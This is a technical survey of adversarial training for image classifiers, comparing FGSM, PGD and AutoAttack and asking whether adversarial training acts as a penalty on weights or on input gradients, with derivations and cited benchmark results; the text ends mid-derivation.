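# Adversarial training as a penalty on weights or input gradients, and what layer-by-layer tests show about robustness to FGSM

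## The FGSM attack, adversarial training and the question of small weights

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, and ordinary training adjusts it on labelled examples until it gets most of them right. The resulting model may label a new photograph correctly but mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model misclassifies it. In adversarial training, an attack alters each batch of training images to make the current model do badly, and the model learns from the altered images with their original labels.

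On standard image benchmarks, adversarial training raises accuracy under attack from about zero to well over half. Why it works is less settled. In the simplest models, training on worst-case inputs is a lot like penalizing large weights, an older technique that takes much less computation. It is not obvious how far this similarity extends to deep networks, or whether a deep network that resists attack does so because the weights nearest the input are small.

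### The loss and its two gradients

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives a probability for each class. In what follows, $x$ is the input, $y$ is the correct label and $\theta$ is all the weights. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

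A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$. It keeps the image fixed and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, is instead taken with respect to the pixel values, with the weights fixed. An attack uses it to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the weight gradient, can also compute the input gradient. CIFAR-10, the benchmark behind most of the figures below, consists of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so its input gradient has 3,072 entries.

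### Norms and dual norms

Both the attacker's limit and the penalty on weights use a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. Three norms are relevant here. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, the L2 norm (ordinary length) is the square root of the sum of squares, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute value. For the weights $w = (2, -1, 2)$, these are 5, 3 and 2.

Now take a linear model whose score is $w \cdot x$, the sum of each weight times its input. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Suppose the size of $\delta$ may not exceed 0.1. The most the attacker can achieve depends on the norm that sets the limit:

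- Under the maximum norm, every input may move by 0.1. The best choice is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, matching the signs of the weights, and the score rises by 0.5, which is 0.1 times the L1 norm of $w$.
- Under the L2 norm, the best perturbation points along $w$ itself. The score rises by 0.3, or 0.1 times the L2 norm.
- Under the L1 norm, the whole allowance goes on one input with the largest weight. The score rises by 0.2, or 0.1 times the maximum norm.

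Norms paired in this way are called dual norms. The dual of a norm, evaluated at $w$, is the largest value of $w \cdot \delta$ over all $\delta$ whose original norm is at most 1. L1 and the maximum norm are dual to each other, and L2 is dual to itself. Most attacks on images use the maximum norm because it lets every pixel change a little. The matching norm for the weights is therefore L1, whereas the most common weight penalty uses L2.

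### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Given a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any input, it sets

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

FGSM moves every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The formula is the first case in the list above with the input gradient in place of $w$. Over a small enough region the loss is roughly linear in the input, and the worst perturbation of a linear function under the maximum norm follows the signs of its slopes. FGSM therefore gives the exact worst case for a linear classifier, but only an estimate for a deep network, because it uses the slope at a single point. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a set of handwritten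 digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A shallow linear classifier had an error rate of 99.9% on the altered digits, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of FGSM's single large one. Each step computes the gradient at the current image, moves the image by $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ for a small $\alpha$, and clips the result back into the perturbation budget. The attack usually starts from a random point within that budget. PGD can follow curvature in the loss that FGSM misses because FGSM uses only one gradient.

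AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if the classifier gets it right against all of them. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists them as two automated versions of PGD, a method called FAB that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. Square Attack guards against gradient masking, where gradients vanish or are misleading, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. AutoAttack is also harsher than PGD alone. One PGD-trained network in the tests by Li and colleagues kept 51.9% accuracy against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, and 48.2% against AutoAttack.

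### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard formulation nests the attack inside the training problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation within budget, for fixed weights. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate the worst perturbation with an attack, such as FGSM in FGSM training or PGD in PGD training.

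Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the loss on clean examples and the loss on FGSM examples. Error on FGSM-altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A control network trained on digits with each pixel moved up or down by $\epsilon$ at random still got 86.2% of the FGSM examples wrong, so the benefit came almost entirely from the direction of the perturbations rather than their size.

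With the usual ten attack steps, one iteration of PGD training takes nine times as much compute as a normal training iteration, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). FGSM training takes far less compute but can collapse without warning, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a case where it left a network with 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. A weight penalty adds almost no compute, so it would save a great deal if it made networks as robust as PGD training does.

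### A scale for robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a specified attack and budget. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which means each pixel value can change by at most eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file.

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) used only the PGD part of AutoAttack to attack an ordinarily trained network with 94.36% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 49.09% at a budget of 1/255, 4.86% at 2/255 and zero at 4/255.

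Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, lists for this budget, the best has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and the average is 53.44% (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). The best model comes from Amini and colleagues, who took an adversarially trained network that already scored 73.71% and added a step that flattens small variations in its internal signals. They acknowledge that this step masks gradients. The improvement survived Square Attack and an attack tailored to the defence, but they ran both checks on a much smaller network. For adversarial training without such an added step, a better reference point is the 74.97% that Wu, Song and colleagues reached in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% for a network with a modified final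 layer, but under an attack protocol designed for that defence, so the result is hard to compare with the others.

Much of the rise to these levels came from more data and bigger networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports results with and without synthetic training images, and the gap between them is wide.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Source |
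|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 images only | PreActResNet-18 | 82.6% | 48.2% | Li and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, no synthetic images | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% | Huang and colleagues |
| With 20 million synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% | Huang and colleagues |
| With synthetic images and very long training | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
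| Adversarial training plus the added flattening step | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.63% | 75.28% | Amini and colleagues |

Experiments on what adversarial training does to a network mostly use small models and no synthetic data, so scores in the forties or low fifties are normal for them. The right ceiling is also below 100%. In a small study with human volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people score about 90% on AutoAttack images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fit their original labels.

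### Weight penalties, and why small changes add up

A weight penalty is a term added to the training loss that grows with the size of the weights. The L2 penalty is $\lambda \sum_i w_i^2$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Its slope with respect to each weight is $2\lambda w_i$, so under plain gradient descent it shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step, which is why it is also called weight decay. The L1 penalty is $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$. Its slope has the same size for every nonzero weight, so it pulls them all towards zero at a constant rate and tends to leave many at zero. People used both penalties long before adversarial examples were known, mainly to stop models from fitting noise in the training data.

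Goodfellow and colleagues linked weight size to attacks with an argument about linear models. Suppose a model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average absolute size $m$. An attacker with a maximum-norm budget $\epsilon$ moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Each move adds $\epsilon$ times the absolute size of that weight to the score. Because every contribution has the same sign, none cancel, and they add up to $\epsilon m n$, which is $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the weights. In the three-number example, $m = 5/3$, $n = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ give the same 0.5 as before.

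With three inputs this is unremarkable. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 and weights averaging 0.01 in size, each input changes the score by about 0.0003, and the total change is about 0.96. That can be enough to reverse a fairly confident decision. The budget limits each input separately, so the total effect on the score can grow as inputs are added. The contributions of random noise of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.01, the typical change from such noise is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. A classifier can therefore label an image correctly despite visible static and still misclassify it after a perturbation too small to see.

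In this argument, $m$ is fixed, but training can change it. (Networks with more inputs usually start with smaller weights, roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the total still grows, but like $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$.) The attacker controls $\epsilon$ and the image format fixes $n$, so the designer of a linear model can reduce $\epsilon m n$ only by reducing the size of the weights.

### The question of the first layer

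In a deep network, only the first layer's weights multiply the pixels directly. Each unit in that layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, as the linear model does, so an attack that changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can shift the sum by at most $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the unit's weights. This raises the question of whether a robust network is simply one with small first-layer weights.

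Early evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that penalizing only the first layer's weights was enough to keep FGSM training from collapsing, which suggests that those weights matter a great deal, but they used the penalty alongside adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on the first layer instead of adversarial training, and found no penalty strength that both let the network learn and improved it.

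There are three broad accounts of what adversarial training does. In the first, it is in effect a penalty on weights, and a network resists FGSM because its weights, especially those in the first layer, are small. In the second, it shrinks the input gradient, which depends on the image and on the weights of every layer together. In the third, it does more than either penalty can, changing how the network responds across the whole region the attacker can reach, including points where the gradient at the original image poorly predicts that response.

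## The case that adversarial training is a penalty on weights

The case for treating adversarial training as a weight penalty starts with linear models, where the inner maximum has an exact solution that contains a norm of the weights. Even for these models, adversarial training matches an ordinary weight penalty only under conditions that the data may not meet.

### The adversarial loss of logistic regression

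Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. It computes a score $w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a constant offset, and converts the score into a probability. The margin is the score multiplied by the label, $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The cross-entropy loss is $\zeta(-m)$, where $\zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$. This function always increases with $z$, and is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large.

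An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the input changes the margin by $y\, w \cdot \delta$. Because $\zeta$ always rises, the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most. Under a maximum-norm budget $\epsilon$ this is $\delta = -\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, which takes $\epsilon \|w\|_1$ off the margin. The adversarial loss is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \zeta\big(-y(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b)\big) = \zeta\big(\epsilon \|w\|_1 - m\big).$$

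FGSM finds exactly this perturbation, since the input gradient is a positive number times $-y\,w$. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the loss in the paper that introduced FGSM, but they left the label out of the perturbation, so the penalty in their printed formula treats the two classes differently. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) pointed out the omission in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*.

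The L1 norm appears here only because the attacker's perturbation is bounded in the maximum norm. An L2 bound gives $\zeta(\epsilon \|w\|_2 - m)$, and in general the norm on the weights is the dual of the norm that bounds the perturbation. So FGSM training resembles an L1 penalty, while training against L2-bounded attacks resembles ordinary weight decay.

For a model with weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, whose L1 norm is 3.5, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ removes 0.875 of margin from every example. If an example has a margin of 1.5, the attack reduces it to 0.625 and raises the loss from about 0.201 to 0.429. (An L2 attack with the same $\epsilon$ would remove only 0.573 and raise the loss to 0.333.) The table compares the added loss with an L1 penalty of the same strength, $0.25\,\|w\|_1$, at three margins.

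| Margin before the attack | Loss before | Loss after | Added by the attack | Added by the L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (confidently wrong) | 5.007 | 5.878 | 0.871 | 0.875 |
| 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.429 | 0.227 | 0.875 |
| 10 (confidently right) | 0.00005 | 0.00011 | 0.00006 | 0.875 |

Adversarial training and an L1 weight penalty raise the loss by almost the same amount on a badly misclassified example. When the model is confidently correct, the attack barely raises the loss, but the penalty still adds its full amount. This happens because adversarial training subtracts the L1 term from the margin, inside $\zeta$, whereas a weight penalty adds it to the loss, outside $\zeta$. Goodfellow and colleagues consider this the main difference between the two methods.

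The same difference appears in how strongly each method pulls the weights toward zero during training. An L1 penalty of strength 0.25 exerts a constant pull of 0.25, whereas the pull in adversarial training is 0.25 times the probability the model assigns to the wrong class on the attacked input. That probability is about 0.35 at margin 1.5 and 0.0001 at margin 10, so the penalty fades as a model reaches large margins. It persists if the model is too simple to reach them, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training then only worsens underfitting.

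They also argue that an L1 penalty overstates the threat further when there are more than two classes. The penalty adds up the weights of every class as if an attacker could exploit them all at once, but a single perturbation rarely aligns with every class's weight vector. For example, adding the same vector to the weights of every class can make the penalty larger without changing any prediction or helping any attack.

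Without adversarial training, even a good linear classifier is very fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed by FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

### Shrinking the weights or turning them

Whether the penalty fades permanently depends on the training data. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten leaves the decision boundary unchanged but multiplies both the margin and the attack's effect by ten. If every training example keeps a positive margin under attack, scaling up the weights always lowers the adversarial loss, so no finite weights minimize it. If the attack can push some example across any boundary the model might choose, very large weights raise the adversarial loss.

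In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved this for linear classifiers without an offset, using the loss $e^{-m}$, which is close to the logistic loss at large margins. They assume that some linear boundary classifies all the clean training data correctly. The threshold for the attacker's budget is the largest distance, in the attacker's norm, that such a boundary can keep from its nearest training example. If the budget is above the threshold, there is one finite solution, which is also the solution of ordinary training with an explicit dual-norm penalty of some strength. If it is below the threshold, no finite solution exists and the weights grow without limit.

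In the second case, adversarial training still changes the model, but by changing the direction of the weight vector. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic version converges in direction to the boundary with the largest margin under attack, for any constant step size. The size of the weights grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

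One of their examples has two training points, $(0.5, 0.25)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, both with label +1, and a budget of 0.25. Ordinary training tends towards weights in the ratio 2 to 1, because that direction gives the first point, the harder of the two, the largest margin for a given weight length. But an attacker can reduce that point's second coordinate to zero, so adversarial training tends towards the direction $(1, 0)$ and ignores the second coordinate. With an L2 penalty, the model would still use the second coordinate. A strong L2 penalty would make the weights roughly proportional to the average of the two points.

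The weight-penalty account is exactly right for linear classifiers when the perturbation budget is so large that none of them can classify all the training data correctly under attack. If some linear classifier can, adversarial training selects a direction for the weight vector but doesn't limit its size.

### Linear regression: ridge, lasso and exact fits

Linear regression predicts a number and uses the squared error as its loss. If the error on an example is $e = y - w \cdot x$, an attacker can move the prediction by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, and will always push it further from the target. The adversarial loss is

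$$\big(|e| + \epsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 = e^2 + 2\epsilon\,|e|\,\|w\|_* + \epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

For an L2-bounded attack, the last term is an ordinary L2 penalty of strength $\epsilon^2$. The middle term is a less familiar penalty that weights the norm by the size of the error. Unlike in classification, a perfect fit does not remove the penalty. With the weights and budget of the earlier example, a maximum-norm attack adds 0.766 to the loss even when the error is zero.

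Ridge regression is linear regression with an L2 penalty on the weights added to the squared error, and the lasso uses an L1 penalty instead. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues worked out when adversarial training gives the same answer as ridge regression or the lasso.

The exact result holds under three conditions. Each input must average zero over the training set, all the target values must be nonnegative, and the trained weights must be small enough that $\|w\|_* \le \min_i |y_i| / \|x_i\|$, where $\|x_i\|$ is the size of example $i$ in the attacker's norm. The second and third conditions keep every prediction no larger than its target, so no error is negative. Because the inputs average zero, the average size of the errors then equals the average target, whatever the weights are, and the middle term becomes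 a constant times $\|w\|_*$. The training loss is then the squared error plus a term that depends only on this norm. The solution under maximum-norm attacks is therefore also a lasso solution, and under L2 attacks a ridge solution, for some penalty strength, although no closed formula converts $\epsilon$ into that strength. When the inputs have a symmetric distribution around zero, the match holds approximately without the other two conditions.

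On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, Ribeiro and colleagues varied the strength of the lasso and of maximum-norm adversarial training, and found the two methods' coefficients almost indistinguishable. Unlike ridge regression, adversarial training sets every weight to exactly zero once the budget $\epsilon$ reaches $\|X^\top y\| / \|y\|_1$, where $X$ is the matrix with one training example per row and the numerator uses the attacker's norm.

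The picture changes when the model has more inputs than training examples, as image models often do. If the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm, the minimum-norm interpolator, minimizes the adversarial loss if and only if the budget is at most

$$\bar\epsilon = \frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty},$$

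where $n$ is the number of examples and $\hat\alpha$ is the vector that maximizes $\alpha \cdot y$ subject to $\|X^\top \alpha\| \le 1$ in the attacker's norm.

Their one-example case shows why there is a threshold. Suppose the only training input $x$ has length 1 and target 1, and the weights are $a\,x$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1. Under an L2 attack with budget $\epsilon$, the loss is the square of $(1 - a) + \epsilon a$. Raising $a$ lowers the first term by the same amount and raises the second by $\epsilon$ times that amount. The best choice is therefore $a = 1$, a perfect fit with no shrinkage, for any budget below 1, and $a = 0$ for any budget above 1. Ridge regression gives $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which falls gradually from 1 as the penalty strength $\lambda$ rises from 0. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same jump in synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 inputs. As they lowered the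 budget past $\bar\epsilon$, adversarial training abruptly began to fit the data exactly, while ridge and lasso approached an exact fit gradually.

Below the threshold, then, adversarial training leads to small weights only by selecting among perfect fits. The choice of norm matters here too. When the attacker uses the maximum norm, Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on how much an attack can hurt the minimum-L2-norm fit grows with the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of about 55 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

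The closest link to weight decay itself comes from L2-bounded attacks. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analysed least-squares regression on Gaussian data with very many input features, trained on one fresh example at a time. The adversarial loss over time matches that of ordinary training with a changing learning rate and a changing L2 penalty, up to constants that do not depend on the number of features. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression.

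Even where the two methods find the same kind of solution, the strength of adversarial training's penalty adapts to the noise in the data. The middle term of the regression formula grows with the errors, so noisier data get a stronger penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues show that a good budget for maximum-norm training does not depend on how noisy the targets are, whereas a good lasso penalty does. Zuo (2018), in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, found the same scaling for FGSM training in a wider family of models that includes logistic regression. When there are many examples and the budget shrinks as their number grows, FGSM training acts like a lasso penalty multiplied by the average size of the noise. It also adds a bias that the lasso lacks, unless positive and negative errors balance out across the inputs. Linear regression meets that condition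 easily, but logistic regression may need a balanced sample. Zuo conjectures that balance also matters in deep networks.

### Weight decay and the tilt of the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, start from the weight penalty instead of from adversarial training. They argue that an L2 penalty gives a model some of the robustness people seek from adversarial training. They begin with an apparent problem for this claim, which is that small weights alone cannot make a linear classifier robust. Halving all the weights and the offset halves the effect of every attack on the score, but it also halves the score, so the boundary and every adversarial example stay where they were.

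They answer that the size of the weights changes which boundary training finds. The margin $m$ is $\|w\|_2$ times the signed distance from the example to the boundary, which is positive on the correct side. When $\|w\|_2$ is large, the logistic loss is near zero for almost every correctly classified example and large only for mistakes, so training moves the boundary to fix the last few errors. When $\|w\|_2$ is small, the loss is approximately linear in the margin, $\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}m$, so every example counts about equally and training maximizes the average signed distance to the boundary.

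For two classes of equal size, that average distance has a simple form:

$$d_{\mathrm{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|j - i\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the average images of the two classes, and $\theta$ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining them. At $\theta = 0$ the boundary is at right angles to that line and the distance is greatest. As $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees the boundary tilts until it runs very close to the data. If the two average images are 10 units apart, the distance is 5 with no tilt, 0.87 at 80 degrees and 0.09 at 89 degrees. Tanay and Griffin blame the tilt on overfitting. Without a strong penalty, the model can fit a few noisy examples by leaning on directions in which the images barely vary, and small changes in those directions then flip its decision.

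They tested this with support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to keep a margin around the boundary. For every pair of MNIST digits, they trained 81 models with penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million. Training error was lowest under weak penalties, average distance to the boundary was largest under strong ones, and test error was lowest in between. There is therefore a trade-off, but a moderate L2 penalty improves both clean accuracy and robustness compared with almost none.

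Tanay and Griffin also reject Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that linear models are fragile because small changes add up over many inputs. They attribute the fragility to a boundary that lies close to the data, however many inputs there are. The two explanations are easier to reconcile than this disagreement suggests, because the maximum-norm distance from an example to the boundary is the size of its score divided by $\|w\|_1$. A boundary is therefore close to the data in that norm exactly when the L1 norm of the weights is large relative to the score. However, Tanay and Griffin measure distance in the L2 norm and average it over examples, so a boundary that maximizes their distance need not be the best defence against FGSM.

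### Shifting the data or scaling the loss

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor put both methods into one formula. For an L2-bounded attack on logistic regression, the adversarial loss is

$$\zeta\big(-\|w\|_2\,(y\,d(x) - \epsilon)\big),$$

where $d(x)$ is the signed distance from $x$ to the boundary. Adversarial training changes $\epsilon$, which shifts every example towards the wrong side by a fixed distance. Weight decay changes $\|w\|_2$, which stretches or flattens the loss. They conclude that weight decay is the sounder tool, because flattening the loss is safe at any strength, while a large enough shift puts most of the data on the wrong side of the boundary.

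They also dispute that the adversarial penalty fades on its own. When they trained logistic regression on FGSM examples of 3s and 7s with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the examples stayed on the steep part of the loss for most of training. The L1 norm of the weights fell steadily, the training loss rose, and only a few weights stayed nonzero. An L1 penalty has the same effects. The theorem of Li, Fang and colleagues would also imply this behavior if no linear boundary can withstand perturbations of this size, which seems likely for 3s and 7s. The experiment is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' argument because the penalty fades when large margins under attack are possible, and here they apparently were not.

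The table below directly compares FGSM training with weight penalties alone on the same task. The first row is Goodfellow and colleagues' result, and the others are from Galloway and colleagues.

| Training of logistic regression, 3s against 7s | Clean error | Error under FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 penalty, strength 0.05, starting from the difference of the average digits | 4% | 59% |
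| L2 penalty, strength 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 penalty, strength 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| L1 penalty, strength 32 | not reported | 25% |
| FGSM training | about 4% | about 29% |

This is the best experimental evidence for the weight-penalty account. At the same clean error, the L1 penalty protects against FGSM much better than the L2 penalty, as the dual norms imply. A very strong L1 penalty does slightly better against FGSM than FGSM training, but its clean error isn't given, so we can't tell how much clean accuracy it loses. The second row also supports Tanay and Griffin, since its starting weights point along the line between the two average digits. Before any training, those weights reduced the FGSM error by 39 percentage points.

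Galloway and colleagues advise against choosing the model with the lowest FGSM error. They built another attack that sets only a few pixels to full brightness, choosing those with the most positive or most negative weights. The FGSM-trained model soon did no better than chance. The undefended model resisted this attack but failed against FGSM, and the model with the L2 penalty held up reasonably well against both. The models differ because FGSM training and strong L1 penalties concentrate the weight on few pixels, while an L2 penalty spreads it out. Concentrating the weight limits the total effect of tiny changes everywhere but leaves the model vulnerable to large changes in those few pixels.

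The CIFAR-10 experiment compared a WideResNet trained with PGD, then the standard robust model, with a four-layer network that had 0.4% as many parameters. The small network was trained with both PGD and an L2 penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Under maximum-norm attacks, the large network was more accurate up to a perturbation size of about 40/255, five times the usual limit, by which point both networks did badly. The small network did better against random pixel swaps. With 26% of the pixel values swapped, it kept 63.1% accuracy, compared with 31.7% for the large PGD-trained network and 15.4% for the same large network without PGD training. It had only a slight advantage against a gradient attack that alters a few pixels, which succeeded 26.9% of the time against the small network and 28.4% against the large one in a test on 100 images.

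The cleaner comparison is between two versions of the small network trained with PGD, one with the L2 penalty and one without. The penalty usually raised accuracy under PGD by three to six percentage points for perturbation budgets below 16/255. This gain is useful, but because both versions were adversarially trained, it doesn't show that weight decay can replace adversarial training.

### What the account predicts for deep networks

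If adversarial training is mainly a weight penalty, a strong enough weight penalty should make a deep network robust without any adversarial examples. Galloway and colleagues give a reason to expect the penalty to have some effect. In a ReLU network without offsets or normalization layers, multiplying every weight by 0.9 multiplies the final scores by 0.9 once per layer, or by about 0.66 in a four-layer network. As in the linear case, this scaling alone changes no predictions, but it makes the probabilities less extreme, so correctly classified images keep contributing to the loss and pushing the decision boundary away.

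Tanay and Griffin found such an effect in LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the attacker needed larger and more recognizable changes to fool the network. They judged these changes on only one example of each digit, so the comparison gives no estimate of robust accuracy. They also report that weight decay seems to help less as networks become more nonlinear.

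Theory for two-layer ReLU networks also separates the effect of weight decay from that of adversarial training. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, analysed a close variant of adversarial training combined with weight decay. They let the data and the number of neurons grow while the attack budget and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. In that limit, training picks one of the most accurate classifiers, and the one it picks minimizes a weighted sum of a complexity term from the weight decay and a gradient term from the attack. The gradient term is the average dual norm of the gradient of the score with respect to the input. For a linear classifier under maximum-norm attacks, it equals the L1 norm of the weights, as in the derivation above. In a network it is a separate quantity, so weight decay need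 not keep it small.

Weight decay also differs somewhat from the penalty in the linear theory, which is an L1 penalty on the weights that multiply the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on the first layer and it failed, but they tested it only briefly and on one kind of network.

The account also predicts that FGSM and PGD training will give the same model, as they should in logistic regression, where FGSM already finds the worst perturbation and PGD can't improve on it. In deep networks the two can give very different models, because FGSM training sometimes ends in catastrophic overfitting, with high accuracy under FGSM and almost none under PGD. A plain weight penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), a network trained with a fast, single-step attack and an added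 L2 penalty still lost its robustness late in training.

One reason for the gap is that a linear model has the same slope everywhere, while a deep network's slope varies from image to image. The linear model's worst perturbation, $-\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, depends on the label but not on the image, so one norm measures how much the perturbation can shift the score on every example. Tanay and Griffin extend their argument to deep networks by replacing $\|w\|_2$ with the norm of the gradient of the score with respect to the input, computed at each image. Weight decay can change that norm only indirectly, through the combined effect of all the layers.

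## The case that adversarial training is a penalty on input gradients

According to the second account, adversarial training acts directly on the input gradient. For a small enough perturbation budget, training on attacked images is nearly the same as training on clean images with an added penalty on the size of the input gradient. The derivation is short and uncontroversial, but experiments are needed to test whether the budgets people use in practice are small enough for the approximation to hold.

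### The first-order derivation

Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the input gradient at a clean image. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot g.$$

The attacker controls only the last term, whose largest value is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of $g$. Under the maximum norm, therefore,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon \|g\|_1.$$

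The FGSM perturbation reaches this maximum. For an L2-bounded attack, the added term is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$ instead. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the result for general norms. It also covers Goodfellow and colleagues' method, which averages the clean loss and the FGSM loss and so halves the penalty to $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_1$.

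This compares the values of two losses, but training depends on their gradients with respect to the weights. In practice, the trainer computes $\delta$ from the current weights and then holds it fixed while updating them. To first order, the update on the attacked image is

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i \nabla_\theta g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope for pixel value $i$. Now differentiate the penalty. The derivative of $|g_i|$ is $\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ times the derivative of $g_i$, so

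$$\nabla_\theta \big(\epsilon\|g\|_1\big) = \sum_i \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\, \nabla_\theta g_i.$$

Since $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, the two extra terms are identical wherever no $g_i$ is exactly zero, so holding the perturbation fixed doesn't change the gradient at this order. The term $\nabla_\theta g_i$ is a second derivative, once with respect to a pixel and once with respect to the weights. FGSM training never computes it explicitly, but gets the same information from ordinary weight gradients at the attacked image.

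### What the approximation gets right and wrong in logistic regression

For logistic regression, the input gradient is $-\sigma(-m)\,y\,w$, where $m$ is the margin and $\sigma(-m) = 1/(1+e^{m})$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. The penalty is then

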